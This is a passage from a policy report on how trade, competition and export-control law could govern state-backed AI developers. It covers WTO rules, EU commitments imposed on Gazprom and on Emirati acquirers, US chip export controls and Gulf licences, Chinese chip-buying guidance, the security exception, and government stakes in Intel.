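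Under WTO law, the test is whether an entity is associated with the state. Wu raises the harder question of how to treat a company whose links run only through the Party, or are informal and involve no direct control. Executives in Western countries also know politicians, so a rule that treated such links as state control would need some basis for distinguishing them from those relationships.

Milhaupt and Zheng's *Beyond Ownership* (2014) had already criticised "ownership bias" in the study of Chinese companies, arguing that a sharp division between state and private firms misrepresented the institutions that shape large companies of both kinds. The argument also applies to private AI laboratories, which Beijing can steer without owning.

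Wu noted that in China's first fourteen years of WTO membership, no government had started formal proceedings accusing it of ignoring a ruling, and he did not claim that the WTO had failed with China. He expected trouble where the treaty was vague or where richer countries had deliberately kept a subject out of the WTO, and he predicted that governments would increasingly write their own rules outside it. In *China's SOE Reform*, Zhou, Gao and Bai (2019) were more hopeful about using existing WTO rules to push China towards a market economy. That strategy depends on a working tribunal, and the WTO lost its appeals court in the same year.

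### An appeal that nobody hears

The public-body ruling was one of the United States' complaints about the Appellate Body. It also accused the body's judges of making law and restricting members' defences against unfair trade. Others defended the judges, pointing to vague treaty texts and scarce resources. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so the body could not hear new appeals from December 2019 and later had no members left. A losing government can still stall a case by appealing.

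In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and other members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree in advance that three arbitrators will hear appeals in disputes between them and that the result will bind both sides. The arrangement has produced few awards. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecommunications patents from suing abroad. Participants that challenge Chinese measures can therefore still get a binding ruling on appeal.

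But the arrangement binds only its participants. When Britain joined in mid-2025, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia had not. A complaint about Humain, Falcon or GigaChat could still end in an appeal that nobody hears, unless the two governments in the dispute made a separate agreement.

The EU had prepared for this in 2021 by changing its own law. If the EU wins before a panel and the other government blocks the result with an appeal, the EU can now retaliate without a final WTO ruling. This change does not make the complaint easier to prove. To get evidence, European officials had domestic laws that let them demand documents from companies without having to sue a foreign government.

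### How Brussels bound Gazprom

EU competition law applies to companies that do business in Europe, whoever owns them. The European Commission enforces it and has often used it against state companies. *State Ownership in Industrial Policy* (Sluijs, 2025) describes several cases in which state postal and railway companies used a protected position in one market to harm rivals in another. The Danish post office delivered unaddressed mail below cost and covered the loss from its legal monopoly on addressed mail. Lithuania's state railway tore up 19 kilometres of track, which kept a competitor from using a shorter route to Latvian ports.

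The Commission applied the same law to Gazprom, a gas exporter just over half owned by the Russian state. In 2015 it accused Gazprom of dividing up the gas markets of eight central and eastern European countries. Its contracts prevented customers from reselling gas across borders, and the Commission believed this had helped Gazprom charge unfair prices in five of those countries.

The two sides settled in May 2018. Gazprom paid no fine and did not admit breaking the law, but it accepted commitments that would bind it for eight years. It had to remove the contractual barriers to resale. Customers who had bought gas for delivery to parts of central Europe could also ask Gazprom to deliver it to Bulgaria or the Baltic states instead, for a set fee, because those countries had poor pipeline links to their neighbours.

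Under the settlement, customers in the five countries could demand a price review if their price was out of line with prices in competitive western European markets, including those at the main gas trading hubs. Using market prices as the benchmark avoided the difficulty of calculating Gazprom's costs. If the two sides could not agree within 120 days, the customer could go to arbitration inside the EU. The commitments imposed no conditions on Gazprom's owner, board or financing.

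The Commission could have fined Gazprom up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for a breach, without having to prove the original competition case. This was valuable because such cases can fail in court. Sluijs notes that an EU court annulled a €77 million fine against the state company Bulgarian Energy Holding, which the Commission had accused of blocking competitors' access to gas infrastructure.

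In March 2020, after a review under the commitments, Gazprom agreed to cut its price to Bulgaria's state gas company by about 40 percent, backdated to August 2019. On 27 April 2022 Gazprom stopped supplying Bulgaria and Poland because they refused to use a new system for paying in roubles. The commitments regulated the terms of sale but did not guarantee continued supply. Their eight-year term ended in May 2026.

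A similar settlement with an AI developer could forbid it to limit where customers use a model and provide for comparing its prices with those in a more competitive market. It would also need to restrict sudden withdrawal of the model. The Commission could impose such terms under competition law only if it had a case, and most abuse cases require the company to be dominant. Gazprom's pipelines made it dominant, but an AI developer with close competitors would not be.

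### What a fair price can hide

The Gazprom settlement dealt with prices that were too high. State funding can create a different problem by keeping prices low. Sluijs describes economic models in which a state company that values output more than profit charges less than cost and harms an equally efficient rival, but he warns that this work is theoretical. The best evidence on whether state companies receive more help comes from manufacturing.

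OECD (2026) covers government grants, tax concessions and below-market loans to 525 of the world's largest industrial firms in 15 sectors from 2005 to 2024. This support came to $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 percent of the firms' revenue. Over the whole period, companies with more than 25 percent state ownership received substantially more support than private competitors, particularly through grants and cheap loans.

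*Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (Matsumoto, Papazian and Sauvage, 2024), an earlier study using the same database, compared the interest each company paid with a base lending rate for the currencies it borrowed in. Companies with less than 10 percent state ownership paid about 3 percentage points above the base rate. Companies with more than 50 percent state ownership paid slightly less than the base rate, even though they had more debt relative to their assets.

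Lenders may assume that the state will rescue a company it owns. Matsumoto and colleagues report that in 2020 the rating agency Moody's rated a Chinese state power company six notches higher than its own finances justified, because it expected government support. Airbus, in which France and Germany each held 11 percent, got one extra notch. The Norwegian aluminium producer Hydro got none, although the state held 34.3 percent, so the size of a shareholding was a poor measure of the advantage it brought.

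If a state laboratory borrows $2 billion for chips at an interest rate 3 percentage points below a private rival's, it saves $60 million a year. That would cover the whole annual loss of the laboratory in the earlier example, which charged $1 for tokens that cost it $4, and no one could detect the cheap loan from its customers' contracts.

Data centres also need a great deal of electricity. Matsumoto and colleagues report that, in a sample of 33 large industrial groups, the quarter that got the most cheap energy were on average 65 percent state-owned, and many of that quarter were in Gulf countries. The groups made aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals, so the finding does not show that Gulf AI developers get the same treatment, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask what they pay for power.

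These findings support the objection that conduct rules miss the advantage of state backing, but they are weaker evidence that state ownership causes that advantage. This is because state companies are concentrated in heavy industry, which borrows more, and in China, where companies of all kinds receive more support. Chinese companies received subsidies equal to nearly 2.5 percent of their revenue, compared with 0.9 percent in North America and less than 0.5 percent in Europe, according to the South China Morning Post. Matsumoto and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing companies within China, where those with more state ownership still received more support.

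Using a model of firms' growth, OECD research also estimates that subsidies account for almost 60 percent of the global market share that growing Chinese firms gained between 2005 and 2023, compared with about 22 percent for all growing firms in the sample. Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* presents work by the Chinese think tank CF40, which disputes the OECD's emphasis on subsidies and objects that its database includes only 147 Chinese firms. But those firms are very large, so the small number matters less for judging global competition than for describing Chinese industry as a whole.

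The sector figures are evidence against a rule aimed only at state-owned companies. Solar panels and semiconductors were among the most heavily subsidised products, yet none of the ten largest companies in either sector had a state stake of 25 percent or more when Matsumoto and colleagues examined them. The OECD's *Government support and state enterprises in industrial sectors* (2023) found particularly high support for companies with state stakes between 25 and 50 percent, most of which would not be covered by a rule that required majority state ownership.

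The OECD database also does not yet count government purchases of shares on generous terms, which some governments have used to support chipmakers. This may be the form of support that matters most to AI, because AI developers raise much of their money by selling shares. Outsiders cannot rely on governments to report the help they give, either. The proportion of WTO members that submitted no subsidy notification rose from 23 percent in 1995 to 70 percent in 2025, and several large Chinese state companies have stopped publishing their accounts online.

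### The EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The EU limits subsidies from its own member governments, but until 2023 it had no general way to deal with foreign subsidies to companies operating in Europe. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which took effect in July 2023, applies to services and company takeovers as well as goods, so it covers subsidised model access, which WTO subsidy rules leave out.

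A company must notify the Commission in advance of two kinds of deal:

- A merger, takeover or joint venture, if the target, the joint venture or one of the merging companies is established in the EU and has at least €500 million in EU turnover, and the companies involved received more than €50 million from non-EU governments in the previous three years.
- A bid for a public contract worth at least €250 million, if the bidder received at least €4 million from any one non-EU country in the previous three years.

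These money thresholds count all "financial contributions", including a government's ordinary purchases at market prices. The Commission decides later whether a contribution is a subsidy. It can also investigate any other business activity on its own initiative, and it can ask to review a smaller takeover before it closes. In April 2024 its officials searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

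A state AI developer that simply sold access to European customers would not have to notify anyone. A private rival could still give the Commission evidence and ask it to investigate, but the Commission could decline.

The Commission first looks for a subsidy, meaning a contribution that gives selected companies or industries a benefit they would not get on the market. It then asks whether the subsidy could improve the company's position in the EU and harm competition there. The regulation lists some kinds as especially likely to do so, including unlimited guarantees of a company's debts. To decide whether a contribution came from a state, the Commission considers the entity that provided it and the government's role in the economy, not just who owns the entity. This inquiry is similar to the public-body test. If a company or government withholds information, the Commission can decide on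 the available facts.

The Commission then applies a balancing test, weighing the harm to competition against the subsidy's benefits for the activity it supports in the EU. It may also consider wider policy aims such as environmental protection. A subsidy for a laboratory that made a medical model freely available to European hospitals might have such benefits. The Commission has much discretion in applying the test, so companies cannot easily predict how it will weigh a medical benefit against a competitor's lost sales.

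If the harm is greater, the Commission can accept commitments from the company or impose its own remedies. It can require a company to give others access to infrastructure, license technology on fair terms, reduce its market presence, repay the subsidy, sell assets or change its governance. It can also block a deal. Officials can therefore use both conduct and structural remedies in the same case.

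China objects to the regulation. Its commerce ministry concluded in January 2025 that the EU's enforcement of it created barriers to trade and investment. The regulation's wide definition of financial contributions imposes a heavy reporting burden, particularly on companies that deal with many state entities, but it also gives the Commission financing records that a rule covering only conduct would not.

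### Two Emirati takeovers

Emirates Telecommunications Group, known as e& and controlled by a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates, wanted to buy most of PPF Telecom, which ran networks in Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and Serbia. The European Commission found that e& had an unlimited state guarantee, because ordinary Emirati bankruptcy law did not apply to it. Lenders charge less interest to a company they believe cannot go bankrupt. The Commission concluded that the guarantee had not distorted the purchase itself, but that the merged company could later use it to expand in Europe in ways its competitors could not afford.

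The Commission approved the deal in September 2024, subject to commitments. The following year it examined a bid of about €12 billion by ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, for the German chemicals maker Covestro. ADNOC also had an unlimited guarantee and planned to put new capital into Covestro. The Commission approved that deal in November 2025, also subject to commitments.

| Company and year | Commitment | Type |
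|---|---|---|
| Gazprom, 2018 | Let customers resell gas across borders | Conduct |
| Gazprom, 2018 | Review prices against competitive markets | Conduct |
| e&, 2024 | Keep its articles of association in line with ordinary bankruptcy law | Structural |
| e&, 2024 | Keep its own and the wealth fund's money out of PPF's EU business, with limited exceptions | Structural |
| e&, 2024 | Tell the Commission about certain future acquisitions | Neither: it supplies evidence |
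| ADNOC, 2025 | Change its articles of association to end the guarantee | Structural |
| Covestro, 2025 | Share sustainability patents with certain other companies on transparent terms | Conduct |

Articles of association are a company's basic internal rules. Changing them ended the guarantees while the state kept all its shares and board seats. In both cases the Commission addressed the source of the advantage, because promises about how e& treated telephone customers would not have changed what its lenders believed. Even with the articles changed, lenders could still expect Abu Dhabi to rescue ADNOC in a crisis, as rating agencies expect China to rescue its large state companies.

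The patent commitment gives other companies some benefit from a business that ADNOC's support may strengthen, but it leaves all of that support in place. An AI developer could make a comparable offer by licensing safety tools or a model's weights on published terms. This would help a competitor that could build on the technology, but would do little for one that had already lost its customers to a subsidised price.

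Both Emirati companies accepted structural changes that their government might well have refused in a trade treaty. They agreed because each wanted to complete a European takeover and could give up the legal privilege in question while staying under state control. The Commission would have less leverage over a developer that wanted only to sell model access, though it could still threaten remedies affecting the developer's European sales. Kenya would have much less leverage than the Commission. If a state laboratory's subsidised prices drove a competitor out of Nairobi, the EU regulation would not apply unless the subsidy also distorted competition in Europe.

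## 2022 to 2026: chip purchases and sales under government direction

Most AI developers want chips designed by Nvidia or another American company, which gives the United States leverage over them much like the leverage the European Commission had over e& and ADNOC. Since 2022 the United States has used export licences to decide who gets those chips and on what terms. China has discouraged its own companies from buying some of the American chips that the United States still allowed them to buy. Chips are therefore the first AI product for which governments have directed both sellers and buyers on a large scale.

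### The American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued its first broad rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Their stated purpose was to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. A year later BIS tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The changes covered less powerful chips and extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been using intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

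In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes the three groups into which the rule sorted countries. Close allies had almost unlimited access, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries in between, including the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

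Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as new data centres there supplied computing power to China.

BIS released an interim final rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

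### A test of identity and use

The main part of the November rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and Russia, so the rule covers China Telecom and Sber.

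The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the figure at about 750.

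A data centre in Nairobi with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to China Telecom without reaching the threshold, but not 800. Renting out 400 at each of two sites would also reach it if the sites shared their workloads, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed in a single small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

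The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence. This presumption gives the data centre a reason to keep records and disclose them, which the GATT rules on state trading never did.

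National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centre operators also need a licence before they start using chips they have already installed to serve restricted companies above the threshold. Operators that were already serving them at that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

None of these questions concerns fair dealing. The Nairobi data centre would still need a licence if it charged China Telecom the same as everyone else, and it could charge a Kenyan hospital double for no reason without breaking the rule. State ownership doesn't matter either, because a private Chinese start-up is restricted and Humain, which is entirely state-owned, is not. The customer's use of the chips matters in one case, because BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest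 products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

The rule can even require a data centre to discriminate between customers. Humain and its partner DataVolt plan to supply computing capacity to the cloud company Nebius at Oxagon. If Nebius rented enough of it to a Chinese developer, someone would need an American licence. The simplest way to avoid needing one would be to refuse the developer, but that would conflict with a duty of non-discrimination.

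If the reasoning in the wheat ruling extends to computing services, it gives Humain a possible defence. A private data centre would also refuse a customer who endangered its supply of chips, so the refusal has a commercial reason. American controls can therefore make it sensible business to treat customers differently by nationality, and this would be hard to prohibit under a conduct rule that allows commercial reasons.

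The rule may face a challenge in American courts. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it banned exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China.

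### Licences for Gulf buyers

American controls had also stopped most large chip sales to the Gulf, because officials feared that the chips would end up in China. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two Gulf companies, Humain and G42, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a quantity that KFGO values at about $1 billion. KFGO describes G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, as state-run.

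The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not specify them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this mandate vague and recommends publishing the requirements. Unless they are published, a company that Humain turned away could not tell whether the licence required the refusal or Humain chose it.

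Humain has since put Nvidia's B300 chips into service in a cloud for Saudi government and business customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). In October 2026, Humain added another 84 megawatts to its arrangement with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

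The UAE obtained more favourable terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned corporations can do so only if BIS approves them individually. The Technology Innovation Institute is part of the government and might therefore qualify, while a company with the same owner and models would have to apply for approval.

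G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are approved until 6 April 2027. To keep their approval, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. If becoming American means moving their headquarters or changing their ownership, the requirement is structural, although they can avoid it by reapplying. The UAE also reaffirmed a commitment to match its AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). This commitment has little to do with how G42 treats its customers or guards its chips.

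Qatar received a much larger allocation on 23 November 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that the US government approved 300,000 advanced chips. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, the country's state-owned AI company.

| Buyer | What Washington allows | Main terms | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
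| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, approved in 2025 | Unpublished security and reporting requirements | Conduct, as far as is known |
| G42 | The same amount in 2025; licence-free chips since July 2026 | Become a US company by 6 April 2027 or apply again | Conduct, with a structural option |
| UAE government agencies | Licence-free chips | Comply with American limits on end uses and end users | Conduct |
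| QAI | At least 100,000 of Qatar's 300,000 chips | American-owned data centres may take the other 200,000 | Division of supply |

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that even the UAE's approved buyers remain subject to the November limits on serving Chinese customers. American licences can therefore control how a state-owned developer sells computing power after it buys the chips.

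The Gulf approvals are the best evidence so far that a government will accept outside limits on its AI developer's conduct. They resemble the 2008 bargain on sovereign funds, but the chip terms protect American interests, and no published term gives other customers equal access or a fair price. The US government can also change the terms at any time. A country without a product in such demand could not impose similar ones.

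### The American government's share

In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD also agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales in China of two less powerful chips, the H20 and MI308, in exchange for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

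In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. BIS set the export conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider applications case by case, whereas it had previously presumed that it would refuse them. These are the main conditions:

- A chipmaker's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.
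- The sales must not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and the application must list those from China and seven other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

The last condition also helps the government collect its share. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, but exempted those that American data centres and other domestic users need. The tariff on a China-bound chip declared at $30,000 would be $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Collecting the money as an import tariff makes the charge easier to defend against claims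 that it breaks either rule.

The tariff may be harder to defend in trade law. The United States promised other WTO members in the 1990s that it would charge no tariffs on semiconductors. If a panel treated the tariff as a charge on exports to China, it might also break the most-favoured-nation rule, which covers export charges. The United States would need the security exception in either case, and the payment weakens that defence because paying $7,500 on a chip does not make it less useful to the Chinese military.

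The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving exports, because it earns more when Nvidia sells more. The government can therefore no longer claim to be a disinterested regulator of Nvidia's sales, even though it has not changed the company's ownership or board.

### What Beijing told Chinese buyers

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese guidance on chips comes from news reports that cite unnamed people. An early exception came on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely.

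Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had gone further, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

The guidance to state-funded data centres was even stricter. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

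Chinese policy was less consistent after Washington allowed H200 sales. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had been told to block the chips and that companies had been told to buy them only when necessary. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large technology companies. By the autumn, Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, according to VietTimes.

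These reports are credible because outlets with different sources describe the same policy, and that policy fits Beijing's published aim of self-reliance. They do not establish exactly what officials said, which companies had to comply or how long each instruction lasted, all of which a WTO complainant would need to prove.

### Whether the guidance breaks China's promises

In paragraph 46 of its WTO entry terms, China promised not to influence state companies' decisions about the country of origin of the goods they buy. That promise would clearly cover an instruction to China Telecom to buy only Chinese chips, even if China Telecom had never wanted to buy from Nvidia or had published a neutral tender.

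State-funded data centres are a harder case, because a private company with a government grant is not obviously "state-invested". A complainant could instead use the WTO's subsidy agreement, which prohibits subsidies that depend on using domestic rather than imported goods. The reported grants and electricity discounts would fit that description. This is probably the strongest claim, because it doesn't depend on who owns the data centre and the complainant doesn't have to prove harm to its own industry.

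For private companies such as ByteDance, the closest precedent is the 1988 ruling on Japanese chips. That case concerned exports, but GATT's ban on quantitative restrictions also covers imports. ByteDance needs Chinese regulators' approval for much of its business, so the regulator's request would be hard to regard as a mere suggestion.

China would have several defences:

- **There was no instruction.** Beijing has not published the reported guidance. It could argue that the press mistook informal advice, or one official's opinion, for government policy.
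- **The companies made a commercial choice.** Availability is one of the commercial considerations in Article XVII. American officials have repeatedly changed which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a sensible buyer might pay more for a Huawei chip that Washington cannot cut off. A buyer worried about backdoors could also treat security as part of quality.
- **The government was buying for itself.** The exemption for government purchases could cover a ministry's own data centre, but paragraph 47 rules it out for a state company's commercial cloud.
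- **The measure protected China's security.** This would excuse a breach even if the complainant proved everything else.

China could argue persuasively that China Telecom made its decisions for commercial reasons, but that defence doesn't answer a complaint about a government instruction. If Huawei's chips were already the better choice, officials would have had little reason to order companies to remove foreign chips from unfinished data centres. China could plead commercial choice and, in the alternative, national security, but evidence that the state intervened for security reasons would make it harder to show that companies had decided for themselves.

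China could also point out that the United States does something similar. In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). That warning also influences which country's chips buyers choose. It helps explain why the United States, whose companies lost most from China's guidance, would be an awkward complainant. It would not excuse China, though, because one member's breach does not cancel another's duty.

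### The security exception in practice

GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO's services agreement has a similar exception, which would apply to rented computing power and probably to model access.

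For decades the United States argued that each government alone decides whether the exception applies. A WTO panel first ruled on this in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed that WTO judges could not review its decision.

The panel disagreed but still ruled for Russia. It divided the question into two parts. Judges decide for themselves whether there is an emergency, which the panel described as a situation such as armed conflict, latent armed conflict or heightened tension. Political or economic disagreements are not enough, but the conflict between Russia and Ukraine after 2014 clearly qualified.

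The government then decides what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do about them, as long as it acts in good faith. It must describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect it. This test is lenient, but Saudi Arabia failed part of it in 2020. A panel accepted some of the measures it had taken during its break with Qatar, but rejected its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's programmes, because that had no plausible connection to Saudi security.

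In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and WTO panels ruled for all four in December 2022. The United States had pointed to excess steel production around the world, but the panels did not consider this grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and in January 2023 appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, and the tariffs stayed in place.

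China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in the same month as the steel rulings. It argued that the controls restricted exports unlawfully and discriminated against China. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. China does not appear to have asked for a panel, so no WTO judge has decided whether the controls are legal.

The controls treat countries differently. Aaronson (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that such controls could violate trade norms of non-discrimination, but notes that trade agreements allow exceptions for national security. The outcome would depend on which of the situations listed in those exceptions applied.

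The American argument would be strongest for goods that supply a military establishment. The stated target of the 2022 and 2023 rules is military modernisation. The same chips can train a model for weapons design or for customer service, and a panel might accept that the United States cannot separate the two uses once the chips have left the country.

A broader objection to the November 2026 rule is that its aim covers technological rivalry as well as military danger. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes that aim as hindering companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models. The exemption for recommendation systems would help the United States show that it had tried to leave harmless business alone, but the sale of H200s for a 25 percent share would suggest that its security concerns were negotiable.

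China would have an even harder time justifying an instruction that kept Nvidia chips out of every state-funded data centre. The risk of backdoors is a plausible security concern for a military or government network, but less so for a data centre that runs a shopping service. The steel panels would not have treated a wish for self-reliance as an emergency. China might cite heightened tension with the United States, but the two countries still trade on a large scale.

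China also has to show that the security exception applies to its special promises. It failed with a similar argument in the 2012 case on raw-material export duties, but paragraph 46 is more favourable to China because it permits influence that is consistent with WTO rules. In a 2009 case about books and films, the Appellate Body read similar words in the protocol as allowing China to invoke a GATT exception. China could argue that the same reasoning covers the security exception.

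### How much of a conduct rule would be left

There is a serious argument that the security exception would leave a conduct rule for AI developers with little effect. Governments choose their own essential security interests, and many now include AI among them. They have started to restrict access to the most capable models as well as to chips. A losing government outside the interim appeal arrangement can block a ruling, as the United States did over steel. Some newer treaties are even more permissive. The CPTPP's security exception has no list of situations for a panel to check, so a government bound by Chapter 17 would have more freedom to favour its own chipmaker than under GATT.

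The exception could also spread, because governments have little reason to respect a rule that their largest trading partners routinely set aside. If the United States treats H200 sales as a security matter, China can do the same when it tells a company not to buy the chips, and Saudi Arabia can do so when Humain chooses its customers.

The first opposing argument is that much AI business has no plausible link to war or an international emergency. A state laboratory does not make anyone safer by charging a hospital in Nairobi more than one in Lisbon, nor does a state data centre by giving its affiliate's chatbot faster service than a foreign competitor's. The Saudi ruling shows that judges can reject a security claim even during a genuine crisis if the measure is unrelated to that crisis.

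Invoking the exception also creates a problem for a government that says its developer is an ordinary business, because the government must claim the developer's decision as its own security measure. That admission could deter foreign customers, and regulators such as the European Commission might use it as evidence that the state directs the company.

The security exception would probably defeat a conduct rule on trade in the most advanced chips between rival powers, whatever the legal merits, because neither the United States nor China seems willing to let outsiders decide whether the exception applies. It should do much less damage to a rule about how a developer treats the customers it accepts. Security may explain why Humain refuses to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese laboratory, but not why it would charge a Kenyan company more than an Indian one for the same 50 chips.

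## 2025 to 2026: governments buy into AI companies, and the question of who counts as state-backed

A rule on how developers treat customers has to specify which developers it binds. Humain and Sber are easy cases because their governments hold most of the votes. But since August 2025 governments have been taking, or discussing, much smaller stakes in private technology companies, some of which also have foreign government investors. These companies count as state companies under some existing legal tests but not others.

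### What Washington has bought

The best-known purchase is a stake in Intel, a chipmaker that this report does not count as an AI developer. On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million of its shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already promised to Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme that makes chips for the government. The government took no board seat and no right to inside information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board except in limited cases. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51 percent.

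The US government so far owns only part of its 9.9 percent stake in Intel. Kasanmascheff explains in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel issued about 275 million shares at first and set aside the other 159 million to release as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. It released about 24 million of them in the first nine months of 2026. The government therefore holds roughly 300 million shares, worth about $19 billion at the price on 1 December 2026. The $27.1 billion figure in *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a hostile Los Angeles Times opinion column, counts all 433.3 million shares.

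Richard Paisner, a shareholder who sued in March 2026 to undo the deal, says Intel had little choice about it. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors did negotiate and got the grants released at once. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act allowed the deal. A hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

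The US government's deal with Intel is one of many. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby count about 30 announced deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion and spread across several departments. Most are in minerals, chips and quantum computing.

### What Washington has only discussed

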